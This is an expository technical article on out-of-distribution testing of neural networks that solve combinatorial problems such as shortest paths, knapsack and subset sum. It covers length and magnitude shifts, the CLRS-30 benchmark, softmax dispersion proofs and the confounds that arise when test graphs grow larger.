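# Out-of-distribution tests for neural solvers of combinatorial problems: longer inputs, new value ranges and perturbed inputs

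## Learned solvers and the three kinds of shift they are tested on

The answer to a combinatorial problem is one of a finite but usually very large set of arrangements, such as routes through a road network, selections of items that fit in a bag, or divisions of a list of numbers into two groups. Many of these problems have exact algorithms, which are correct on inputs of every size. A learned solver is a neural network that maps a problem instance to an answer. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned from solved examples rather than set by a programmer.

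Researchers call the study of such networks neural algorithmic reasoning. Hardly anyone in the field needs a network that sorts, since ordinary programs do that perfectly. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) acknowledge this about their own sorting network in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. They want to know whether training can produce a computation that stays correct beyond the training data. A problem with a known algorithm suits this test because the right answer is always available for comparison.

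### One instance, from input to loss

For example, suppose three two-way roads connect towns A, B and C. A–B is 2 km long, B–C is 3 km and A–C is 7 km. The input is the list of road lengths, (2, 3, 7). The label, or correct answer, is the list of shortest distances, (2, 3, 5), because going from A to C through B is shorter than taking the direct road. An instance generator produces many such pairs by drawing road lengths at random and running an exact algorithm to get the labels.

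Suppose the network outputs (2.1, 2.8, 6.0). A loss function turns the mismatch into a single number, which for mean squared error is (0.1² + 0.2² + 1.0²)/3 = 0.35. Training repeats this over many thousands of instances and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

In a second common form of the same problem, the network predicts which town comes just before each town on the shortest route from A. For C the right answer is B. If the network gives B a probability of 0.7, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) describes breadth-first search this way. The network computes a score for every pair of nodes, and each node points to its highest-scoring partner. Unlike a predicted distance, a pointer can be marked right or wrong without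 choosing a tolerance for error.

### The tasks

Nine tasks recur in the experiments. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, used all of them, along with two others.

- All-pairs shortest paths: given the edge lengths of a graph, find the shortest distance between every two nodes. The textbook method, Floyd–Warshall, allows one more node k as a stopover at each stage and replaces the distance from i to j with the distance through k whenever that is shorter.
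- 0/1 knapsack: given items with weights and values and a bag with a weight limit, find the largest total value that fits. Each item goes in whole or stays out.
- Convex hull: given points in the plane, mark those that a rubber band stretched around all of them would touch.
- Connectivity: for every two nodes of an undirected graph, decide whether some path joins them. Hashemi and colleagues list this task as strongly connected components, or SCC.
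- Quickselect: mark the k-th smallest number in an unsorted list. The name belongs to an algorithm, but the network has to match only its answer.
- Subset sum: decide whether some of the given numbers add up to exactly a given target.
- 3SUM: decide whether any three of the given numbers add up to the target.
- Balanced partition: split a list of numbers into two groups with sums as close as possible, and give the remaining difference.
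- Coin change: find the fewest coins, from given denominations, that make a target amount.

The answers to shortest paths, knapsack, balanced partition and coin change are numbers, and the answers to the other five problems are labels. Several of the nine, including knapsack and subset sum, are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. But when the numbers are small and whole, a program can get exact answers by dynamic programming, which fills in a table of partial answers.

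### Training distribution, test distribution and risk

The generator's settings (how many items, which range of numbers, how likely an edge is) fix a probability distribution over instances and their answers, written $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the training examples and $D_{\mathrm{te}}$ for the test examples. If the two are the same, the test is in-distribution and reveals little about a learned solver. Mahdavi and colleagues compared architectures on finding a graph's articulation points, the nodes whose removal breaks it into more pieces. Every architecture reached 100% accuracy on graphs like those in training, but accuracy on graphs from outside the training distribution ranged from 69% to 88%, depending on the architecture.

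An out-of-distribution test draws its instances from a different distribution. For a network $h$ and a loss $\ell$, Hashemi and colleagues define the out-of-distribution risk as the expected loss there:

$$R_{D_{\mathrm{te}}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{te}}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

In practice one draws $m$ test instances, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_m,y_m)$, and takes the average loss:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

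Under this definition, a model generalizes from $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ to $D_{\mathrm{te}}$ if its risk on $D_{\mathrm{te}}$ "remains comparable" to its risk on $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$. This leaves some room for interpretation because the comparison depends on how error is measured. If every road length is multiplied by ten and the network makes the same percentage errors as before, its mean squared error rises a hundredfold.

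### Length, magnitude and perturbation

Three kinds of shift cover most published tests. Suppose a network has trained on maps of three towns each, with roads 1 to 10 km long.

A length test uses inputs with more items, points or nodes than any in training, but draws the numbers from the same range as in training. If we add a fourth town, D, with a 1 km road to C, the shortest route from A to D runs through B and C and is 6 km long. This route has three legs, while a shortest route on a three-town map has at most two.

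However, changing the size of an input usually changes other properties too. In a random graph where each possible edge is present with probability one half, a node has 7.5 neighbours on average when the graph has 16 nodes and 31.5 when it has 64. A neural network that relies on the number of neighbours will fail on the larger graphs mainly because that number has changed, rather than because the input is longer.

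A magnitude test uses inputs of the same length as in training, but with numbers outside the training range. The three towns with roads of 20, 30 and 70 km are an example, with the correct answer (20, 30, 50). Hashemi and colleagues call this value generalization and require only that the test distribution contain magnitudes that never occurred in training. They regard success on this test as the clearest evidence that a network has learned a rule instead of a lookup table.

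A perturbation test alters part of an existing instance, either at random or to try to cause an error. Shortening the direct road A–C from 7 km to 4 km changes the shortest distances to (2, 3, 4), while lengthening it to 9 km leaves them at (2, 3, 5), so the tester has to know whether an edit changes the answer. Hashemi and colleagues propose this as a third axis for the field and call it adversarial-attack generalization. They write the altered input as $x_{\mathrm{adv}} = A(x)$ with $\|x_{\mathrm{adv}} - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $A$ is the rule that makes the change and $\varepsilon$ caps its size. Their definition requires low risk under the worst change within the cap, which is much stricter than requiring low risk under a random one.

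### Softmax attention and its kernel

Many learned solvers are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. An attention layer lets each item in the input collect information from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the steps. Three learned matrices turn the items' features into vectors: a query $q$ for the item that is collecting, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every item $j$ it may collect from. Then come three operations:

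$$e_j = q^{\top}k_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j/\theta)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(e_l/\theta)}, \qquad y = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j v_j$$

The first gives each item a score, the dot product of its key with the query. The second, softmax, turns the $n$ scores into positive weights that sum to one. The third uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, $y$, which is the layer's output for the collecting item. Lowering the temperature $\theta$ shifts weight toward the highest score. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and the top weight rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5.

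The displayed line is the attention kernel, the part of the layer that scores items against each other and combines them by those scores. The kernel excludes the layers that process each item on its own, the way numbers enter the network, the read-out of the answer, and the network's depth and width. A fair comparison of kernels leaves all of these unchanged, for example by only replacing softmax's weighted average over items with a maximum.

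Researchers have a specific reason to examine how softmax behaves on longer inputs. Finding a minimum or the k-th smallest number requires picking out one item and ignoring the rest, but softmax gives every item a nonzero weight. As the input grows, the weight spreads over more items, an effect known as dispersion.

### CLRS-30, the standard length test

Until 2022 most groups generated their own data, so their results were hard to compare. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced a common dataset, CLRS-30, in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It is based on the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS after its four authors' initials. They found 94 candidate algorithms and data structures in the book and kept 30, including sorting, searching, shortest paths, string matching and convex hull. They left out NP-hard problems because they wanted reliable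 labels for large inputs, and tasks with numerical outputs because scores would then depend on how a network represents numbers. Of the nine tasks above, CLRS-30 therefore covers only shortest paths (as edges on the route, not distances), convex hull, strongly connected components and Quickselect.

CLRS-30 represents every instance as a graph with one node per item. An encoder turns the input into vectors, a processor network repeatedly updates them with the same weights, and a decoder converts them into the answer. The original dataset has 1,000 training examples per algorithm, each with 16 nodes, and, for most algorithms, 32 test examples with 64 nodes each. Numerical inputs lie between 0 and 1 in both training and test data, so CLRS-30 tests length shift but not magnitude shift.

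In the first results, accuracy fell sharply on longer inputs. A message-passing network, in which nodes repeatedly exchange vectors, scored above 90% on nearly every task at 16 nodes but averaged 44.99% at 64 nodes. The best of the five architectures averaged 50.84% at 64 nodes.

Later work used more varied training data. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, generated new examples throughout training, mixed sizes up to 16 and varied the density of the graphs, while still testing at size 64. *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (2023) gives one such mixture of sizes: 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16. Some of the rise in scores since 2022 probably comes from this change in training data rather than from better architectures.

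CLRS-30 also supplies hints, the intermediate states of the textbook algorithm, as optional extra targets. Insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 passes through 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, before it reaches the sorted list. A network that trains with hints has to predict a version of each of these states, and its loss is a sum:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{output}} + \sum_t L_{\mathrm{hint}}^{(t)}$$

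Hints are meant to push the network toward the algorithm's own step, which it could then repeat for longer on larger inputs. Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress, but later results have mostly been unfavorable. Mahdavi and colleagues trained one message-passing network with and without hints. It averaged 51.02% with them and 60.04% without, and it did better without them on 22 of the 30 algorithms. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) likewise found that their network did better on most tasks without hints. The network stores a vector for every pair of nodes and updates it through a third node, much as Floyd–Warshall does.

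*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the latest scores. Its networks, trained without hints, average 97.04% with one network per task, 97.20% with a single network for all thirty tasks, and 97.98% when the type of network is chosen for each task. FloydNet averages 96.64%.

### What a pass is meant to show

A high score on such a test is supposed to be evidence that the network has learned a rule that holds at every size and scale, and not just the statistics of its training set. Hashemi and colleagues write that a model that excels in all three regimes "offers strong evidence of having internalized the underlying combinatorial procedure".

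The rule a network learns need not be the textbook algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran the standard CLRS insertion-sort network on 64 lists of 16 numbers and decoded its internal state after every step. By step 4, half of the lists already decoded to a fully sorted answer, while insertion sort itself finished none of them before step 14. The network was sorting by some other method, which would be acceptable if it worked at every length, but the network's correct outputs are not evidence that it runs insertion sort.

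The inference is valid only if the test is sound, and a test can fail in two opposite ways. The first is to give a correct solver a bad score. If the road A–C is shortened to 4 km but the label stays at 5 km, Floyd–Warshall is marked wrong for correctly answering 4. Running an exact algorithm through the test before any network would expose the mistake. Ties cause a milder version of the same problem. Mohsenvand trained a network to pick the highest-priority item from a set and tested it on sets of up to 16,384 items. The network got at most 0.05% of the sets wrong at each size, and every error fell on a set whose top two priorities were equal at the computer's numerical precision. Those errors lower the network's score but are not evidence of a faulty rule.

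In the second, a trivial predictor scores well. With 64 small positive and negative whole numbers to choose from, almost any small target is the sum of some subset, so a program that always answers yes will be right on almost all such subset-sum problems. Real benchmarks have subtler cases. Mahdavi and colleagues reached 98.69% on the CLRS-30 task of finding bridges, the edges whose removal disconnects part of a graph, but they did not call the task solved. Most of the bridges in the test graphs were in simple chains attached to a large connected piece, and a network that had learned only to recognize such chains could have scored nearly as high.

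## What proofs establish about larger and rescaled inputs

Testing a network on inputs of 64 or 1,024 items does not show how it performs on larger ones. A proof can cover all sizes, but only for networks and inputs that meet its assumptions, and trained networks often do not. The results range from a proof that softmax attention must spread its weight too thinly as inputs grow to a proof that 23 particular trained networks are correct at every size.

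### Why softmax weights shrink

Suppose an attention layer has to pick one item out of $n$. The right item scores 5 points higher than its rivals, which all have the same score. At temperature 1, softmax gives the right item a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, this weight is 0.95 with 8 items, 0.70 with 64 and 0.13 with 1,024. The layer outputs a weighted average, and with 1,024 items about 87% of the weight in that average is on the wrong items, even though the right item's score still leads by 5.

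Veličković and colleagues proved that this happens whenever all scores stay between two fixed limits, $m$ and $M$. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/\theta}$. Therefore

$$\alpha_k \le \frac{e^{M/\theta}}{n\,e^{m/\theta}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{(M-m)/\theta}$$

Swapping the two limits gives a matching lower bound, so every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

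In a standard transformer whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary, scores stay between fixed limits that depend on the learned weights and not on $n$. The inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, and the layers that process each item separately are continuous, so their outputs also lie in such a region. Attention averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the convex hull of those vectors. The same argument applies to real numbers from a fixed range, as in a length test. In a magnitude test, the inputs leave that range and the scores may spread further apart, so the bound from the training range no longer applies.

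Solving for the lead shows how large it has to be. To give the right item a weight of at least $p$ against $n-1$ equal rivals, its lead $\Delta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\Delta}{\theta} \ge \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a weight of 0.9 at temperature 1, the right item's score has to lead its rivals' scores by 4.1 with 8 items, 6.3 with 64 and 9.1 with 1,024. The combined weight of the rivals grows in proportion to their number, while the weight of the right item grows exponentially with its lead, so each doubling of $n$ requires only about 0.69 more. Some earlier networks multiplied the scores by $\log n$, which supplies this growing lead.

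The input size at which a particular network will fail depends on the range of its scores, so the theorem does not give that size. Veličković and colleagues measured this range in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The range averaged 5.69 across attention heads and reached 14.78. At temperature 1, a range of 5.69 caps every weight at about 0.07 on an input that long, while a range of 14.78 imposes no cap until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens.

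Dispersion is also a problem only for tasks that depend on a single item, such as Quickselect or finding the minimum in a shortest-path update. Averaging a list needs evenly spread weights.

The theorem does not apply to a network that breaks one of its assumptions, for example by using a temperature of zero, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring item. But if training left a wrong item with the highest score, lowering the temperature makes the error worse. So the theorem is a reason to expect softmax to fail on long inputs, but it is not evidence that replacing softmax with a maximum will work.

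### Networks whose structure matches the algorithm

The positive results mostly concern shortest paths from one starting node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves this problem by storing the best distance found so far for each node and repeatedly updating it:

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big]$$

Here $v$ ranges over $u$ and its neighbours, $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge between $v$ and $u$, and $w(u,u)$ is zero. On the map with roads A–B, B–C and A–C of 2, 3 and 7 km, the first round from A gives B a distance of 2 km and C a distance of 7 km. The second round lowers C's distance to 2 + 3 = 5 km. The rule is the same for any number of towns and any unit of length.

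A message-passing network can reproduce this update if each node takes the minimum of its incoming messages and the part that computes a message learns to add two numbers. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explained why it helps to build the minimum into the network and leave only the addition to training. They proved that the output of a plain feedforward network with ReLU units approaches a straight line along any direction away from zero. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network trained to square numbers up to 10 might continue with a slope of about 20 for larger inputs, giving 300 for the square of 20 instead of 400.

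Linear extrapolation is correct for addition. But if nodes sum their messages instead of taking the minimum, the network that computes the messages has to learn a nonlinear function to compensate, and that function will probably be inaccurate outside the training range.

The proof assumes two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and train in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range.

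The line must also have the right slope. Xu and colleagues proved that the network learns a linear rule correctly, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from zero, including negative ones. When they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one constant, errors outside the training range were much larger. Road lengths, item weights and coin values are all positive, so ordinary training sets for these problems do not meet the condition. A network may still extrapolate well to larger positive numbers, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

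Xu and colleagues proved their claim for a whole message-passing network on only one task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The proof requires training graphs that vary enough in their largest and smallest neighbour counts, which rules out training only on rings, where every node has two neighbours. For shortest paths they reported only experiments, in which errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense.

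Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, supplied a proof for shortest paths. Their network takes minimums over neighbours, and its loss includes a penalty for every nonzero weight:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta\,\|\theta\|_0$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number that are not zero, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The training set must include certain small graphs, mostly short chains of nodes. If the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, then on every graph the theorem covers, the output $h_v$ for each node satisfies

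$$(1 - M\varepsilon)\,d_K(v) \;\le\; h_v \;\le\; (1 + M\varepsilon)\,d_K(v)$$

where $d_K(v)$ is the correct distance after $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford and $M$ is the number of training nodes that count toward the loss.

The proof counts nonzero weights. A network with $L$ layers, each with small feedforward parts of $m$ layers, can run $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford with $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights, and no network with fewer can fit the small graphs. A network close to the minimum loss therefore has no spare weights to store anything else, and the chains fix the values of the weights it has. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon < \eta < 1/(2M(mL+mK+K))$. When $m$, $L$ and $K$ are all 2, the count is 10, so $M\varepsilon$ is below 1/20 and no distance can be off by more than 5%.

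The guarantee covers both larger graphs and longer edges because the error is a percentage. It requires nonnegative edge lengths whose sum stays below the large number used to mark nodes not yet reached, so it does not cover magnitude tests that push the sum above that number. It also covers only $K$ rounds. Longer routes require running the network repeatedly, which may compound its errors.

The theorem also does not show that training will reach such a low loss. Gradient descent cannot directly minimize a count of nonzero weights, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the weights' absolute sizes instead. They report that their trained two-round network met the theorem's condition, which anyone can check by computing the original loss after training.

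They then tested it on random graphs of 100 to 1,000 nodes, averaging five neighbours per node at every size. The average relative error stayed at about 0.4% with the penalty and 2% without it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two rounds from a single source reach only about 31 nodes (1 + 5 + 25). Running the network three times covers six rounds, which reach most of the graph. The error at 1,000 nodes was still 0.4% with the penalty, but 9.5% without it.

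For some tasks, a guarantee about rescaled inputs is much easier to get. The position of the k-th smallest number in a list depends only on the order of the numbers, so replacing 3, 9, 4 with 300, 9,000, 301 leaves it unchanged. Such a replacement is a problem symmetry, a change to the input with a known effect on the answer. Mohsenvand proved that if a network receives only comparisons between numbers (which is larger, and whether they are equal), any replacement that preserves those comparisons leaves its output unchanged. Such a network therefore passes a test that changes the numbers' sizes but keeps their order, whatever it learned in training. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and on a computer two large numbers that are close together may round to the same value.

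### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist is much weaker than a proof about trained weights. Hashemi and colleagues proved a result of the first type for max-plus dynamic programs, which use only maximums and additions:

$$d_v(t+1) = \max_{u:\,(u,v)\in E}\big[\,w_{uv} + d_u(t)\,\big]$$

This is the Bellman–Ford update with a maximum in place of the minimum, on a directed graph with edge set $E$ and no cycles. For any such graph with $N$ nodes and any number of steps $T$, they showed that there is a network with their attention kernel, $T$ layers and $N$ heads per layer that computes every intermediate value exactly. (A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.)

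The proof builds the network by hand, with one head for each node $v$. That head gives a score of zero to every node with an edge into $v$ and an extremely low score to all others, then takes the maximum of $w_{uv} + d_u(t)$. The network's weights therefore encode the graph's edges and their lengths, so a different graph needs different weights, and a graph with more nodes needs more heads.

The construction uses seven layers of eight heads each for seven steps on an eight-node graph. Hashemi and colleagues trained networks with one layer and two heads, which have to handle a new graph in every example. They describe their test results as validating the theory, but the theorem does not apply to networks of that size and does not address training.

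Proofs that no suitable weights exist are more useful to a tester, since they hold however the network is trained. Mohsenvand gives one for depth-first search, which follows each path through a graph as far as it can before backing up. His network applies the same layer repeatedly. He proved that for the network to be right on every graph with $n$ nodes, the number of passes through the layer must grow faster than any fixed power of $\log n$, unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel algorithm, which most researchers doubt. If their doubt is correct, a network of this type with a fixed number of passes will fail on some larger graph even if it is perfect at 64 nodes.

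### What an efficient instance generator leaves out

The tester also needs correct labels, which are hard to produce for NP-hard problems. In the subset sum problem, the task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. If some do, that subset is a short proof of the "yes" answer. Problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs make up the class NP, and those whose "no" answers have such proofs make up coNP. Nobody knows how to give a short proof for every "no" answer to subset sum, and most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ.

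*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that, if NP and coNP differ, no polynomial-time generator can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem with its correct label. A generator is a program that turns random bits into labelled instances. The bits behind an instance labelled "no" are a short proof of that label, because anyone can rerun the program with them and get the same result. If the generator could produce every "no" instance, every "no" answer would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. The instances it does produce therefore belong to a strictly easier problem, in which both answers have short proofs.

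Yehuda and colleagues also trained a network on the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver and made 99 altered copies of each pair, all with the same answer as the original. After 15 million examples, the network scored 94.2% on new data from the same generator. Its accuracy was lower on the full set of 537 million pairs of small queries, where always answering "no" scores above 90%, and lower still on a balanced set with the largest queries.

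The theorem concerns how running time grows with input size, so it does not rule out correct labels for small benchmarks. A program can check all 256 subsets of eight numbers, and dynamic programming can handle long lists of small whole numbers. But keeping the numbers small makes the problem easy, so a high score on such instances is not evidence that a network can solve the NP-hard version.

The theorem does not apply when a slow, exact solver labels random instances, but this method yields fewer examples. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a sufficiently sparse sample has the same weakness, since an efficient generator could have produced it. They propose reaching the missing instances with sound perturbations, which are changes to an instance after which the correct answer is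 still known for certain.

### Proofs about particular trained weights

Mohsenvand proved that individual trained networks are correct at every input size. Most of the networks read a list of statements about who is whose parent and decide whether one person is an ancestor of another, which is equivalent to deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes. Each network stores a few bits for every pair of names and updates them in a loop.

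The design makes a proof possible. Bits can turn on but never off, and an extra bit can never turn a "yes" into a "no". The update for a pair depends only on a limited number of input patterns and stored bits, so a program can list every case in a finite table. Two checks on that table are enough to cover inputs of every size.

One check rules out false "yes" answers. When the right answer is "no", the second person is outside the group made up of the first person and their descendants. Mohsenvand built a small template with people inside and outside this group in every possible role. Any larger input with the answer "no" maps onto this template, and at each loop, every bit that is on for a pair is also on for the matching pair in the template. So if the network answers "no" on the template, it answers "no" on all such inputs.

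The other check shows that the network finds every true "yes" in time. If the network can recognize a chain of statements by joining the chain's two halves, each loop doubles the length it can handle. A chain of $L$ statements then takes at most $t_0 + \lceil\log_2 L\rceil + 1$ loops, where $t_0$ is the number needed for a single statement. A chain of 1,000 statements takes at most $t_0 + 11$.

Networks learned the task in 23 of 28 training runs, and Mohsenvand proved all 23 networks correct. This simple halving argument covers 21 of them. He extended it for the other two after seeing that it did not cover them. This does not weaken the result, because each extension is a valid proof. The proof-checking language Lean also confirmed both checks for nine networks, although a separate program had to read the table from the weights.

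The checks rejected all five failed runs. One had learned to follow a chain step by step, taking 200 loops for 100 statements when the limit was 11. At the normal loop limit, it was wrong on only 4 of 3,000 random inputs, so it would have scored 99.9% on an ordinary test.

The proofs assume that the family relations contain no cycles and that each statement and question names two different people. They do not cover mistakes made by the language model that converts the sentences into the network's inputs. They also do not extend to an ordinary softmax transformer, whose continuous internal values do not reduce to a small table.

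### What to vary in a test

A test for dispersion should mainly vary the number of items, ideally by doubling it repeatedly while holding the range of values fixed. It should separately vary the right item's lead over its rivals, because a narrow lead causes failure at smaller sizes. With equal rivals, the top weight falls to one half when $n - 1 = e^{\Delta/\theta}$, where $\Delta$ is the lead and $\theta$ is the temperature. For a lead of 5 at temperature 1, this happens at about 149 items. Measuring the lead at the training length therefore roughly predicts the size at which the weights will become too spread out. If accuracy collapses at a much smaller size, something else is probably wrong.

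The results on extrapolation suggest two kinds of magnitude test. One multiplies every number by the same factor, which moves an input further along a direction that training may have covered. The other changes the ratios between numbers, for instance by making one road a hundred times longer than the rest, which tests new directions. Tests on graphs should separately vary the number of nodes, the number of neighbours per node and the number of edges on the correct route, because the correct route in a graph of 1,000 nodes may have only a few edges.

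For NP-hard problems, the tester should also change the instance generator. One option is to test every instance of some small size, as Yehuda and colleagues did, and compare the solver's score with that of a trivial baseline.

The slow network that Mohsenvand's checks rejected shows why testing on random inputs is not enough. A test of connectivity or ancestry should include chains of chosen lengths, much longer than those in training, and should run the network with the same number of loops it will use in practice.

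## Experiments with longer inputs

When an input gets longer, several of its other properties usually change too, and any of these changes can lower a learned solver's score. To attribute a failure to length, the tester has to hold the other properties fixed or vary them separately.

### What else changes when the input grows

Random graphs are the clearest example. CLRS-30 uses the Erdős–Rényi model, in which each possible edge is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each of the $n$ nodes has $n-1$ possible neighbours, so the average degree (the number of neighbours per node) is

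$$d = p(n-1)$$

With $p$ fixed, average degree rises with graph size, so either could cause a drop in accuracy. Setting $p = d/(n-1)$ keeps the expected degree at $d$ as $n$ changes. To keep the average of 7.5 neighbours per node that a 16-node graph has at $p = 0.5$, $p$ must fall to 0.119 at 64 nodes and to 0.0047 at 1,600. The tester can also hold $n$ fixed and vary $d$.

If the average degree $d$ stays fixed as the graphs grow, the largest graphs are often disconnected. A large random graph has about $ne^{-d}$ nodes with no neighbours, which for $d = 7.5$ is almost none at 64 nodes but 0.9 on average at 1,600. The tester can discard disconnected graphs, let the average degree grow with $\ln n$, or use random regular graphs, in which every node has exactly $K$ neighbours.

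Graph depth, the distance from the starting node to the farthest node, can shrink as graphs grow. If each pair of nodes is connected with probability $p = 0.5$, two nodes have no neighbour in common with probability $0.75^{\,n-2}$, which is 0.018 at 16 nodes and about 0.00000002 at 64. A 16-node graph therefore has about one pair of nodes more than two steps apart, while almost no 64-node graph has any. Breadth-first search, which moves one step further from the starting node each round, reaches every node of such a 64-node graph in two rounds. If the degree is fixed instead, depth grows with graph size, but only in proportion to $\ln n$. Testing solvers on deep graphs requires other shapes, such as mazes, grids and long chains.

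The label share, or fraction of answers in each class, often shifts as well. If the task is connectivity and $p$ is 0.1, a 16-node graph has 3.3 isolated nodes on average, so many pairs have no path between them. A 64-node graph has only 0.08 on average, and a program that always answers yes is right on more than 99% of pairs. Fixing the average degree $d$ mostly solves this, because the fraction of nodes in the largest connected piece then depends on $d$ and hardly on $n$. One can also build each graph from two separate connected halves, so about half of all pairs are connected at every size.

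Larger inputs also require more predictions, so whole-graph accuracy can fall sharply while accuracy per node stays the same. If a network gets each node right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 16-node graph right 85% of the time, a 64-node graph 53% of the time and a 1,600-node graph almost never. A tester therefore needs both figures. Numerical answers may also grow beyond the training range, as the total value of a knapsack does when there are more items. The length test then also becomes a test of magnitude, unless the tester has the network predict pointers instead of distances or selects instances whose answers stay in range.

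The number of steps the network runs also differs. A network that passes messages along edges moves information one edge per step, so 32 steps cannot cover a route of 40 edges. But errors can build up with each extra step. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, separated the length of a computation from the size of the input using Conway's Game of Life, in which a fixed rule updates a grid of live and dead cells. Each input consists of a grid of at most 17 × 17 cells and a number of updates, $k$, and the answer is the grid after $k$ updates. Some tests used starting grids from training but required 1, 2, 3 or 10 more updates than training did. The network ran the same number of internal steps on every example. It scored 66.1% within the training range and 65.8% on average outside it, although the second figure also covers new starting grids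 and could hide a drop at ten extra updates.

A longer input needs position codes that the network never received in training. A network that learns a separate code for each of 16 positions has no code for position 17. CLRS-30 avoids this by giving node $i$ the number $(i-1)/n$, but the gap between consecutive nodes' numbers then shrinks from 1/16 in training to 1/64 on the larger test graphs.

### The 2022 audit of CLRS-30

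Mahdavi and colleagues examined several of these problems within months of the benchmark's release and published the final version of their study in 2023. They used depth-first search to show the effect of position codes. A network that was perfect on 16-node graphs failed on a 16-node piece cut from the first quarter of a 64-node graph. The piece was an ordinary graph of the size used in training, but its codes ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to 1.

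To fix this, they replaced the evenly spaced position codes with sorted random numbers on half of the training graphs. On 64-node tests, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 31.7% for depth-first search, from 26.6% to 47.9% for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and from 80.7% to 92.1% for choosing the cheapest order in which to multiply matrices. String matching stayed at about 8%. The position codes that transformers commonly use did much worse, averaging 24.5% over seven tasks, compared with 60.5% for the original codes and 66.2% for the random ones.

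They also found the graphs unrepresentative. Most tasks used $p = 0.5$, and random graphs with the same $p$ look much alike, so 1,000 training examples include few unusual ones. The training data may not determine which algorithm to learn, since different algorithms can produce the same outputs. On trees, for example, breadth-first and depth-first search give identical pointers.

Uniform test graphs are just as harmful, because a shortcut can work on all of them. Mahdavi and colleagues' network scored 98.69% on finding bridges. To check this result, they generated 1,000 pairs of graphs, each graph with two dense communities. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities, which made that edge a bridge. The other graph had a second connecting edge, so the first was no longer a bridge. Guessing would get both graphs right 25% of the time, but the network got both right in only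 seven pairs, or 0.7%. A score so far below chance suggests that it gave the same answer to both graphs in nearly every pair.

Validation scores did not help in choosing between networks. On the bridges task, accuracy on larger graphs rose from about 30% to above 90% after accuracy on training-size graphs was already almost perfect. On the matrix task, networks with the same initial weights all reached 99.5% at the training size, but some scored about 60% on larger inputs and others about 80%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues saw a similar pattern on an arithmetic puzzle when they varied which of the network's repeated steps received training signal. The setting with the best in-distribution score, 99.6%, scored 17.9% on targets outside the training range, while another setting scored 96.3% in distribution and 71.2% outside the range. They ran each setting only once, so part of that gap may be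 due to chance.

Mahdavi and colleagues built three datasets of random regular graphs to separate the effects of size and degree. The first doubles the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and keeps four neighbours per node. The second keeps 32 nodes and doubles the neighbours per node from four to eight, and the third doubles both. Each entry below gives the percentage of nodes with correct answers, then the percentage of graphs with no errors.

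| Task | More nodes | More neighbours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 / 97.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Depth-first search | 81.8 / 3.7 | 98.9 / 81.6 | 74.6 / 0.1 |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 95.3 / 53.2 | 85.7 / 4.5 | 87.0 / 6.7 |
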